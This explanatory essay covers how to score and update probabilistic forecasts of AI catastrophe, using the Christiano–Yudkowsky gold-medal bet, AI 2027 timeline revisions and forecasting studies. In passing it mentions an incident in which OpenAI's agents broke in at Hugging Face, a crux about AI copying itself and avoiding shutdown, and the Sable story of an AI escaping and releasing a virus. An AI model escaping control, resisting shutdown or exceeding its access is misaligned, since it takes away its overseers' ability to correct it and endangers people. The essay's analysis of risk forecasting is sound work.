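Someone who trusts both forecasters equally can average their probabilities. This mixture gives loss of control 50% and each of the other families 12.5%. If loss of control is the cause, the mixture's surprise is 1 bit, against 0.32 for the concentrated forecast. If another family is the cause, the mixture's surprise is 3 bits, against 2.32 for the spread forecast. Either way, the mixture is 0.68 bits worse than the better forecast and 1.32 bits better than the worse one.

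An equal mixture of two forecasts can score at most 1 bit worse than the better one, because it gives the actual outcome at least half the probability that the better forecaster gave it, and halving a probability lowers the score by exactly 1 bit. The loss is smaller here because the other forecaster also gave that outcome some probability. By the same reasoning, an equal mixture of eight forecasts can never score more than 3 bits worse than the best of them, since 2³ = 8.

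The mixture's expected surprise is 3 − 2q, which is lower than either forecaster's when q is between about 34% and 66%, so an onlooker with a credence in that range should prefer the mixture to both original forecasts. For someone confident in one forecaster, the mixture offers protection they expect not to need, though it adds a modest 0.68 bits of surprise compared with the 2 bits added by choosing the wrong forecaster.

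### Sharpness helps if the forecast is calibrated

A forecast's entropy is the surprise that the forecaster expects from it, calculated by multiplying each outcome's probability by its surprise and adding up the results. The concentrated forecast of causes has an entropy of 1.12 bits, and the spread one has 2.32 bits, the highest possible for five outcomes. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally likely causes that would give the same entropy, which is about 2.2 for the concentrated forecast and 5 for the spread one.

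Lower entropy means a sharper forecast. If a forecaster is calibrated, her average surprise over many cases should be close to her average entropy. If the concentrated forecaster could make the same forecast for many separate catastrophes, and loss of control caused only half of them, she would average 2.32 bits of surprise instead of the 1.12 she expects, with the extra 1.2 bits due to overconfidence.

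A calibrated forecaster's average surprise equals the average entropy of their forecasts, so the sharper of two calibrated forecasters must score better. This explains why Gneiting and colleagues prefer the sharpest of the calibrated forecasts. In the earlier rainy-town example, the forecaster who says 20% every morning averages 0.72 bits of surprise a day, and the one who studies the clouds averages 0.37.

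The rule gives a reason to prefer a sharper forecast only if that forecast is calibrated. Nobody can yet check the calibration of forecasts of AI catastrophe, so a concentrated forecast's lower entropy is not a reason to prefer it.

### One zero can ruin a record

The same town had a third forecaster, who only ever said 0% or 100%. If it rained even once after he said 0%, his average surprise would be infinite, however many perfect forecasts followed. This is because surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability he gave to what happened, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

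Forecasters of AI catastrophe can easily make the mistake of giving a family of scenarios 0%, perhaps because they've never heard a convincing story about it. Suppose someone gives loss of control 80% and geopolitical shift 0%. Moving one percentage point from loss of control to geopolitical shift adds only 0.02 bits to her surprise if loss of control is the cause, but reduces her surprise from infinity to 6.64 bits if geopolitical shift is the cause. For the same reason, she should give some probability to a catch-all for causes she hasn't listed.

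The Brier penalty on a yes-or-no question can't exceed 1, even for a forecaster who gave zero probability to something that then happened. That suits everyday forecasting, where one careless error shouldn't outweigh years of good work, but it is too lenient for rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance and another gives it 0.01%, and it happens. Their Brier penalties are 0.980 and 0.9998, which are nearly equal even though the first forecaster thought the disaster a hundred times as likely. Under the logarithmic score, their penalties are 6.64 and 13.29 bits.

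### Near misses on the severity ladder

Degrees of harm have a natural order, so a forecaster who expected a few hundred thousand deaths was nearly right about a disaster that killed two million. Causes have no such order, so if the cause turns out to be misuse, a forecaster who expected concentration of power was no closer than one who expected loss of control.

Neither of the scores above can measure this. Suppose a disaster kills two million people. These two invented forecasts both gave 10% to the correct severity level on the earlier ladder.

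| Harm | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50 deaths | 10% | 70% |
| 50 to 1 million deaths | 70% | 10% |
| 1 million deaths to a tenth of humanity (what happened) | 10% | 10% |
| A tenth of humanity or more | 10% | 10% |

Both forecasters have 3.32 bits of surprise and a Brier score of 1.32, even though A warned of a serious disaster and B mostly expected little to happen.

The ranked probability score fixes this by scoring exceedance probabilities. At each death threshold, it squares the difference between the exceedance probability and the outcome (1 if the threshold was reached, 0 if not), then adds up the squares. Forecast A gave 90% to at least 50 deaths, 20% to at least a million and 10% to at least a tenth of humanity. The first two thresholds were reached and the third wasn't, so A scores 0.1² + 0.8² + 0.1² = 0.66. Forecast B gave 30%, 20% and 10%, so it scores 0.7²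 + 0.8² + 0.1² = 1.14. Each term is a Brier score for a yes-or-no question, so the ranked score is proper too.

The choice of rungs still matters, because a ladder with many rungs below a thousand deaths and only one above a million would mostly test forecasts of small accidents.

### Yudkowsky, Christiano and the missing predictions

Forecasts can be scored this way only if the forecasters wrote down probabilities beforehand. The long argument in late 2021 between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an example of a dispute without such probabilities.

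Christiano expected gradual progress, arguing that a technology usually improves in small steps when many people work on it and a lot of money is at stake, and that a slightly worse version of anything important comes first. He therefore expected AI to visibly transform the economy before any system was powerful enough to take over. Yudkowsky expected AI to cross a threshold of general ability and then improve extremely fast, perhaps with no economic boom beforehand.

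Christiano's and Yudkowsky's forecasts differed in spread as well as in content. Christiano put most of his probability on trends continuing. Yudkowsky said in a November conversation with Christiano that his own worldview was that "mostly the future is not all that predictable with a few rare exceptions". He spread his probability over the paths AI development could take, but the outcome was one of his exceptions, and his forecast of it was very concentrated because he was confident that powerful AI would kill everyone.

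Yudkowsky argued that events kept surprising people who thought like Christiano. His examples included AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Christiano answered that neither had surprised him much, and that if Yudkowsky thought his own view predicted events better, he should name some future events and bet on them.

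Christiano and Yudkowsky's dispute over Go shows the trouble with arguing about past surprises. In a September conversation with Ajeya Cotra, who also works on AI forecasting, they discussed how far DeepMind's programs had departed from the earlier trend. Christiano first put the best program about five years ahead of the trend, then rechecked the figures and said ten. Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had searched in hindsight for a measure that made progress look smooth. Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014. Neither produced a probability he had given to such a program in advance, so their surprise can't be compared in bits.

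By November, Yudkowsky and Christiano were arguing about EfficientZero, a system that learned to play Atari video games from very little practice. Yudkowsky thought the reported results, if true, flatly contradicted Christiano's view. Christiano accepted that the system might need only a quarter of the practice its predecessor did, but he guessed that the previous two years had brought twofold and fourfold improvements. He also argued that a rival can't win much by citing isolated events to which he himself would have given 10%, unless the rival gave them a higher probability without losing too much on the "boring" outcomes that make up the other 90%.

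Suppose, using figures Christiano suggested for a possible series of bets, that Yudkowsky gives each of five startling developments a 20% chance and Christiano gives each 5%. Yudkowsky gains 2 bits on Christiano for each development that happens and loses 0.25 bits for each that doesn't. If none happens, Christiano finishes 1.2 bits ahead, but if just one does, Yudkowsky finishes 1 bit ahead. Yudkowsky's more spread forecast scores better in the long run if startling developments come more than about 11% of the time. We can't tell whether they do from a list of famous surprises, because it leaves out the occasions when nothing startling happened.

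### Why near-term bets were hard to find

Christiano said he would bet on practically any topic in AI and expected to do better than Yudkowsky on nearly all of them. Yudkowsky struggled to name an event to bet on, partly, he thought, because both men forecast the next few years by extrapolating existing trends and so expected much the same things. They also cared about different measurements. Christiano liked to forecast revenue and investment, but Yudkowsky expected regulation to hold back AI's effect on the economy, so his theory didn't imply sudden jumps in revenue even if the technology itself jumped.

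Machine translation was the closest example of the difference between a concentrated forecast and a spread one. Christiano expected Yudkowsky to have a broader distribution over who would build a great translation product and how good it would be. Christiano put more probability on Google's researchers building one by unexciting methods. But a forecaster with a broad distribution has few good bets, because he has to know which unlikely event to bet on.

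Yudkowsky named some events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. Christiano's post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* and the comments below it record two of them. The first was that the world economy would double in a four-year period before the world ended. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth, but complained that Yudkowsky could hardly collect on such a bet until just before the end. The second was that somebody would spend $10 trillion on training a single AI model. Christiano didn't expect that to happen before the danger from AI became critical either, so they turned out not to disagree about it.

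This imbalance weakens Yudkowsky's claim to have the better record. If a view implies that events will be ordinary until the final catastrophe, years of ordinary events give it no advantage over its rivals. They count against it only if they were less likely under that view than under its rivals.

### The bet on a gold medal

They eventually found one clear disagreement, over whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in any year from 2022 to 2025. The IMO is an annual contest in which the world's best school students attempt six problems over two days. The AI had to be built before the contest.

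Christiano first put the probability below 4%. He raised it to 8% after looking at old problems and medal thresholds and noticing that four correct solutions are sometimes enough for gold. Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Christiano pointed out that anyone who wanted more credit for a success should state a higher number in advance. When Yudkowsky didn't, Christiano treated his forecast as exactly 16%. A commenter who wasn't defending a theory said 30%, on the intuition that gold would be easier than most people thought.

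| Forecaster | Probability of gold | Surprise if an AI wins gold | Surprise if none does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 8% | 3.64 bits | 0.12 bits |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 2.64 bits | 0.25 bits |
| Commenter | 30% | 1.74 bits | 0.51 bits |

Yudkowsky stood to score 1 bit more than Christiano if the predicted event happened, and Christiano stood to score about an eighth of a bit more than Yudkowsky if it didn't. Christiano would have had to win about eight such bets to make up for losing one.

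Before the 2025 contest, Christiano set out his terms for judging the bet in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He wanted only fully correct solutions to count, with at most four and a half hours for each day's problems and no adjustments to the system after its makers had seen the problems. The deadline also caused some confusion, because Yudkowsky had once spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano said he would probably have given 10% if an AI had been allowed to attempt the 2025 problems until the end of that year.

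In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the announcement in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, the model worked under the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access. Google announced the same result, and both companies' models solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. The market paid out on "yes", with Christiano's confirmation. Yudkowsky's forecast scored 1 bit better than Christiano's, and the commenter's scored 0.9 bits better than Yudkowsky's.

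For an onlooker who had trusted the two men equally and took the bet at face value, 1 bit of evidence would make Yudkowsky twice as credible as Christiano. Christiano originally suggested that weighting, then moved it to a footnote because neither of them had thought hard about the question. Another commenter thought a factor of 1.05 was more reasonable. The bet mainly compared two quick guesses about how hard olympiad problems are for machines.

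Luck may have played a part too. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the problems were unusually uneven in difficulty. The five that the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already do, and the sixth was exceptionally hard. With a more even spread, the models might have fallen short of gold that year. Christiano had given 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem, and neither company's model solved it in 2025. Yudkowsky had given no number for that question, so Christiano couldn't recover any of his lost score on it.

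But Christiano didn't blame his loss on luck. Before the contest, he wrote that public progress in AI mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He had also thought a dedicated theorem-proving program was the most likely way for an AI to win gold, but general language models won it instead. His 8% covered every route to a medal, so his surprise at the actual route should have been greater than 3.64 bits.

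When he made the bet, he said that losing would be some evidence that his error bars were too narrow, but would reveal little about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had been working on theorem proving. That was the main question he and Yudkowsky had been arguing about, and they never found a bet that tested it.

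## How should each kind of forecast change as evidence arrives?

Nobody can score a forecast of AI catastrophe until the catastrophe happens or the deadline passes. Evidence arrives long before then, and probability theory has a rule for how much it should change the forecast.

### Bayes' rule and a warning sign

Bayes' rule gives the credence someone should have in a claim A after learning some evidence E:

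P(A | E) = P(E | A) × P(A) / P(E)

Here P(A) is the credence in claim A before the evidence arrives, P(E | A) is the chance of seeing evidence E if A is true, and P(E) is the chance of seeing E whether or not A is true.

Suppose the concentrated and the spread forecaster agree about a particular warning sign. If a loss of control is coming, the sign has a 60% chance of appearing beforehand. In every other case, including other kinds of catastrophe, it has a 20% chance. (The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a possible example, though someone would have to judge how likely such an incident was in a world where people stay in control.)

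The concentrated forecaster gives loss of control 16%, so she puts the chance of seeing the sign at 0.16 × 0.6 + 0.84 × 0.2 = 26.4%. If the sign appears, her credence in loss of control rises to 0.16 × 0.6 / 0.264 = 36.4%. Her combined credence in the other four families falls from 4% to 3%, which brings her total for catastrophe to 39%. The spread forecaster's credence in loss of control also rises, from 4% to 11%, and his total becomes 26%.

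| Probability of catastrophe | Concentrated forecaster | Spread forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 20% |
| If the sign appears | 39% | 26% |
| If it doesn't | 13% | 18% |

The difference is easiest to explain using odds, the probability for a claim divided by the probability against it. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it's false. Both forecasters start at odds of 1 to 4, and both give the sign a 20% chance if no catastrophe is coming. If one is coming, she gives the sign a 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 52% chance, because she thinks it would probably be a loss of control. He gives it 28%. Her likelihood ratio is therefore 2.6 and his is 1.4.

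If s is loss of control's share of catastrophes, the ratio is 1 + 2s when the sign appears and 1 − s/2 when it doesn't. A larger share moves both numbers further from 1, so concentrating belief on loss of control makes this evidence count for more, whether or not the sign appears.

This doesn't make the concentrated forecaster more responsive to evidence in general. A sign of misuse with the same likelihoods of 60% and 20% would raise her probability of catastrophe only to 22%, while his would again rise to 26%. Evidence that is equally likely under all five families would move both forecasters by the same amount.

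### Today's credence is the average of tomorrow's

Before the concentrated forecaster knows whether the sign will appear, she thinks her forecast will probably fall. There is a 73.6% chance that it drops by 7 points, to 13.0%, and a 26.4% chance that it rises by 19, to 39.4%. The average of these outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, equals her current forecast (0.264 × 39.4% + 0.736 × 13.0% = 20%).

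They always balance. For any claim A and any evidence E that might or might not appear,

P(E) × P(A | E) + P(not E) × P(A | not E) = P(A and E) + P(A and not E) = P(A).

The left side is the expected future credence and the right side is today's. Evidence with more than two possible results adds more terms to the sum without changing the total. The equation assumes the forecaster will update by Bayes' rule, so it doesn't apply to someone who expects to forget things or to panic.

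In 2023 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used this rule to examine his own growing fear of AI. He argued that a rational person can sometimes predict which way their belief will probably move, contrary to a common misunderstanding. In his example, someone gives an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", a 50% chance of doom if it is and a 10% chance if it isn't. Their credence in doom is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42%. It has an 80% chance of rising to 50%, but they shouldn't move to 50% now, because it also has a 20% chance of falling to 10%.

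Someone can even expect to grow more worried about something that probably won't happen. In an example Carlsmith credits to the AI researcher Katja Grace, a person is on a boat going down a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill, so the person's credence in dying is 8%. If there's no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. The person will probably see no sign, and their credence in dying will then rise to 10%. Someone who expects powerful AI and thinks it will probably turn out fine is in roughly this position as the technology gets nearer.

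### How far a credence can be expected to rise

Such predictable worry has limits. Under Carlsmith's rule, nobody should give more than a 1/x chance that their credence will ever reach x times its current level. Suppose the chance of reaching x times today's credence p is q. Even if the credence falls to zero in every other case, its expected value is at least q × xp. That expected value must equal p, so q can't exceed 1/x. The limit applies to reaching the higher figure at any time, because the average must also equal p for someone who plans to stop the first time they reach it.

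Either forecaster should therefore give at most a 50% chance that their 20% will ever rise to 40%. But they can give up to an 89% chance that it will one day fall to 10% or less, by the same argument applied to their 80% credence in no catastrophe.

The rule sharply limits how much people with extremely low estimates can expect to change their minds. Carlsmith cites the philosopher David Thorstad, whose estimate was about one in five million. Anyone with that estimate should think there is at most a one in 10,000 chance that they will ever see evidence that raises it to 0.2%. If an impressive new model would raise it that far, they must have thought such a model almost impossible.

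Carlsmith found the same kind of mistake in his own work. In 2021 he put the chance of doom by 2070 at 5% and the chance that the relevant sort of AI would exist by then at 65%. Together these imply that, faced with such AI, he would be about 92% confident of being fine. On reflection he expected to be much more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate of doom. He thinks he had not intuitively believed what he accepted intellectually. He also warns against defending an old estimate for the sake of consistency, because one that was simply wrong should be dropped quickly.

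### A test for changing one's mind too much

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, the economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019) turn the expected-credence rule into a test that doesn't require knowing the evidence. They measure movement by adding up the squared changes in a credence.

If p₀ is today's credence and p₁ is the next one, the expected value of (p₁ − p₀)² equals the expected value of p₁² minus p₀², because the expected value of p₁ is p₀. When the steps are added up, everything in the middle cancels, which leaves the expected square of the final credence minus p₀². Once the question resolves, the final credence is either 0 or 1. Both numbers are their own squares, so the expected square is just the expected final credence, p₀. The expected total movement is therefore

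p₀ − p₀² = p₀(1 − p₀).

For a forecast that starts at 20%, the expected movement is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A catastrophe with no warning would move the forecast from 20% to 100% in a single jump, a movement of 0.8² = 0.64. A single drop to zero would be a movement of 0.2² = 0.04. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 0.16, and the average movement must be the same if clues arrive along the way.

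The two forecasters therefore expect the same total movement, however they divide their 20% among causes. The loss-of-control sign accounts for about 8% of her expected movement and 0.6% of his. He should expect the rest of his to come from other evidence or from the outcome itself.

Christiano has said he might give 33% one day and 66% another, which looks excessive by this standard. Each such swing has a movement of 0.11, so three would exceed the total of 0.25 that someone starting at 50% should expect before the question is settled. Grace has suggested to Carlsmith that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, and that different parts come to mind on different days. If so, the swings mostly reflect what someone is thinking about that day, and the average of several days' answers is probably a better estimate than any one of them.

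One person's forecasts on one question rarely give strong evidence that they change their mind too much. A rational forecaster who starts at 20% has at most a 5% chance of a total movement (the sum of squared changes) above 3.2, but reaching that would take 80 changes of 20 percentage points each. Augenblick and Rabin made the test more informative by pooling many questions. Among more than 3,000 forecasters who gave probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, they found about 20% more movement than the forecasters' gain in certainty justified. People who moved too much on one event tended to do so on others. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair, by contrast, moved by about the right amount once Augenblick and Rabin had removed very rapid fluctuations.

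The excess seems to come mainly from weak evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, gave 500 people clues of 16 different strengths about which of two equally likely possibilities was true. People overreacted to clues that were right less than about 64% of the time and underreacted to stronger ones. They treated clues only slightly better than a coin toss as about twice as strong as they were. Sports betting and stock options showed a similar pattern, with too much movement long before the result and too little near the end.

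The warning sign is about as informative to the spread forecaster as a clue that is right 58% of the time, and to the concentrated forecaster as one that is right 72% of the time. If the experiment carries over to catastrophes, real people would overreact to the sign in the spread forecaster's position and underreact in the concentrated forecaster's, so their responses would differ less than they should. Carlsmith's worry that gut feelings respond too slowly to evidence therefore fits the concentrated forecaster better than the spread one.

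### The changing dates of the AI 2027 authors

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster there, helped write *AI 2027*, the scenario in which AI research speeds itself up. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* is an unusually full record of their updates. It lists their median dates for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. A median date is the one by which a forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. Some of the earliest figures are rough reconstructions.

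| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In early 2026, journalists treated the later dates as a retreat from a prediction of 2027, partly because they confused the most likely year with the median. In April 2025 the authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but Kokotajlo's median was already 2028. The launch announcement, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

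The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, then moved both medians about a year and a half earlier. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete was doubling every four months or so, faster than either man had assumed. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of how long those tasks must be before AI can replace a company's programmers, from three years of human work to one, because Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 had impressed him. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed to the original forecast, said in its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) that the two men had "snapped back" after a year of drifting towards its own later date. FutureSearch moved its date for superhuman coders by only one year, from 2032 to 2031.

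By August the dates had become slightly earlier. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were also more confident, because extrapolations from task length, programmers' productivity and company revenue gave similar answers. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods. The AI Futures Project admits that a subconscious wish to confirm existing views may have influenced those choices.

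The largest revision came on 10 November. A few days earlier METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speed-up that large by November a probability of under 4%, so the news carried at least 4.6 bits of surprise. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues now all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving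 before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030.

Bayes' rule requires a large change after a large surprise. But Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who covers AI news, argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people who updated after the report were catching up on updates they should have made earlier. The companies had already described how fast their internal work was going, and he asks what people had expected METR to find. His complaint is about the 4%. If that figure should have been much higher, the forecasters should have updated months earlier, which would have left a smaller change to make in November.

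It's also hard to say how strong the new evidence is. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. It says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of what METR saw had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders are therefore updating mainly on METR's judgment.

The volatility test can't settle whether the authors' dates moved too much when they went from 2027 to 2030 and back, though the movement looks excessive. Augenblick and Rabin prove that no sequence of expected values is suspicious by itself, because expected values, unlike probabilities, have no fixed scale. Median dates have a similar problem. If a forecaster's probability is spread thinly over many years, a small change in credence can move the median a long way. The test would need a series of probabilities for one fixed claim, such as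 that expert-level AI will exist by the end of 2027.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether shared evidence and argument bring people closer to agreement. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The participants read, debated and forecast together over eight weeks in 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

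The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% by the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the arguments had not caused their changes. Each side could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding didn't explain why they still disagreed.

They also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could do dangerous things such as copy itself and avoid shutdown. On average, participants expected the answer to a top crux to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the median pair.

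Bayes' rule helps explain this. The odds corresponding to 20% are about 208 times those corresponding to 0.12%. If the two groups agree on how likely some evidence is with and without a catastrophe, they multiply their odds by the same number, and the ratio between their odds stays the same. Three independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 2.6, would take the worried group from 20% to 81% and the sceptics from 0.12% to 2%. Both groups would have updated correctly, but the gap between them would have grown from about 20 percentage points to about 79.

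Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought AI better than people at nearly all economically relevant mental work would probably exist by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI to displace humanity as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The worried group gave a 40% chance that at least one of a broader set of very bad outcomes would happen within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave a fairly similar 30%. The worried group put most of that probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs over the whole period. A decade without any of these outcomes would therefore be much stronger evidence against the worried group's view than against the sceptics'.

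### Choosing the warning signs in advance

A related project, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), tried to find better evidence to watch for. The researchers asked three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. They then asked which earlier events were at least 10% likely and would change that figure a lot. From the answers, they wrote 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was, and how their forecast of extinction would change if it did or didn't happen.

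A question's value of information is how much a forecaster should expect the answer to change their forecast. A question scores low if it asks about an event that would change the forecast a lot but is almost impossible, or about a likely event that wouldn't change it. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

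The most informative question was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale by 2050 and meet an ineffectual response. Learning the answer would give a forecaster 6.3% of what they would gain from knowing for certain whether extinction will happen. Learning the outcome of a well-known bet on whether a machine will pass a version of the Turing test would give 0.27%. The exact ranking is not very reliable, because only eight people made the estimates and they judged very small probabilities quickly.

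Superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harms, while experts also valued questions about whether developers had aligned advanced AI. The running example predicts roughly this difference if one group thinks mainly about loss of control and the other about many causes, but the study didn't ask participants how they divided their probability among causes.

### An hour at Harvard

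People without a settled view may change their minds much faster. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience of a book event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, then answered questions and objections from Kestin for 35 minutes and from the audience for another 13. Attendees judged how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies proceeded largely unimpeded.

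Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median rose from 50% to 70%. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% didn't change their answer. The median exaggerates the change because people chose from seven ranges instead of giving exact numbers, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
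|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The pattern is reasonable if newcomers heard arguments that the others already knew. Some of the change may also come from politeness or social pressure, since the audience had just spent an hour with a speaker who wanted them to worry. The result for experts comes from only two people.

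Under the expected-credence rule, no one should expect talks arguing that AI is dangerous to raise their credence on average. A whole audience can still move the same way after one talk, because everyone heard the same case and it may have been better than they expected. Listeners know beforehand that the speaker will make the strongest case available, whether or not the danger is real, so the evidence is how good that case is compared with what they expected and how well it survives objections.

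### Explaining the evidence away

A forecaster with several scenarios in mind can react to almost any news by moving probability between them without changing the total. If the loss-of-control sign doesn't appear, either forecaster could still give a total of 20%. The concentrated forecaster might decide that the real danger is an AI clever enough to hide, while the spread forecaster might decide that misuse was always more likely.

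Moving probability between scenarios can be legitimate. Suppose the concentrated forecaster's 16% for loss of control consists of 8% for an open version, which always produces the sign, and 8% for a hidden version, which has the ordinary 20% chance of producing it. These average to the 60% chance of the sign that she started with. If the sign doesn't appear, the open version falls to zero and the hidden version rises only to 8.7%, so her total for catastrophe still falls from 20% to 13%. To stay at 20%, she would have to give the hidden version more probability than her earlier estimates allow.

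She could consistently stay at 20% if she thought the sign was equally likely with or without a catastrophe, but then seeing it shouldn't have raised her probability either. Carlsmith recalls overhearing someone in 2018 say, in effect, that he would accept empirical arguments for worry but only theoretical arguments for comfort. That policy violates the expected-credence rule. Sceptics can make the opposite mistake by treating every quiet year as reassurance and every incident as a fluke.

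This is harder to do if a forecaster has recorded how likely each sign is under each family, and under no catastrophe, before anyone knows whether the sign will appear. *Conditional Trees* used a similar approach, in which forecasters had to say how they would respond to either answer.

A forecaster who spreads belief across several families can more easily discount one missing sign, because most of the probability lies in the other families. But broad good news should still lower the forecast. Suppose each of the five families has its own sign, which has a 60% chance of appearing if that family is coming and a 20% chance otherwise, and the signs are independent given the outcome. If none of the five appears, the probability of catastrophe falls from 20% to 11% for both the spread and the concentrated forecaster.

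## Why do detailed scenarios seem more probable than they are?

A forecaster needs an initial credence before she can use Bayes' rule to revise it. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to count, so people judge partly by how easily they can picture one. Psychologists have found since the 1970s that such judgments depend heavily on wording. A vivid story can make one outcome seem too likely, and a list of causes can change how probable the whole category seems.

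### A detail can only lower the probability

For any two claims A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) ≤ P(A),

because P(B | A), the chance of B if A is true, can't exceed 1. The concentrated forecaster gives loss of control 16%, so she can give the story of Sable, the AI that escapes and releases a virus, at most 16%. Each further event in the story should lower her figure, unless that event was certain to follow from the rest.

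Psychologists call it a conjunction fallacy when someone judges two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) describe the best-known example in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. Students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Most ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller".

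Professional forecasters made the same kind of mistake. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants, most of them analysts from industry, universities or research institutes. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would suspend relations. The second group's average estimate was more than three times the first's, even though the second prediction can't come true unless the first does. Tversky and Kahneman found smaller gaps for two other pairs of predictions, one of which they gave to students.

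| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Outcome alone | Outcome with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood drowns over 1,000 in North America (students) | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

Tversky and Kahneman attribute the error to the causal link between the events. People naturally consider how likely a break in relations would be after an invasion, and their high answer raises their estimate of both events happening together. A simpler problem supports this explanation. Of 115 students, 58% thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. Only 29% of another group made the mistake when the age and the heart attack belonged to different men, which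 removed the link.

Adding a motive can have the same effect. Students ranked several possible findings of a police investigation into a smuggler. Only 23% thought he was more likely to have killed an employee than to be a drug addict. The figure was 50% when the finding was that he had killed the employee to stop them from talking to the police.

Each group in the Istanbul experiment saw only one of the two statements. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay that applies the experiment to futurists' predictions, points out that the result therefore can't be explained by participants reading "suspend relations" as "suspend relations without an invasion". The word "probable" can't be the whole explanation either, because Tversky and Kahneman found the same error when people chose between bets on rolls of a die.

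The Istanbul averages conflict, but that doesn't show which one is wrong. Perhaps the first group had not thought of Poland, and its 0.14% was too low. Tversky and Kahneman allow for this, since they think people overestimate events that make a good story, underestimate events that don't, or do both. Neither the invasion nor the suspension happened in 1983, but that hardly helps to choose between 0.14% and 0.47%.

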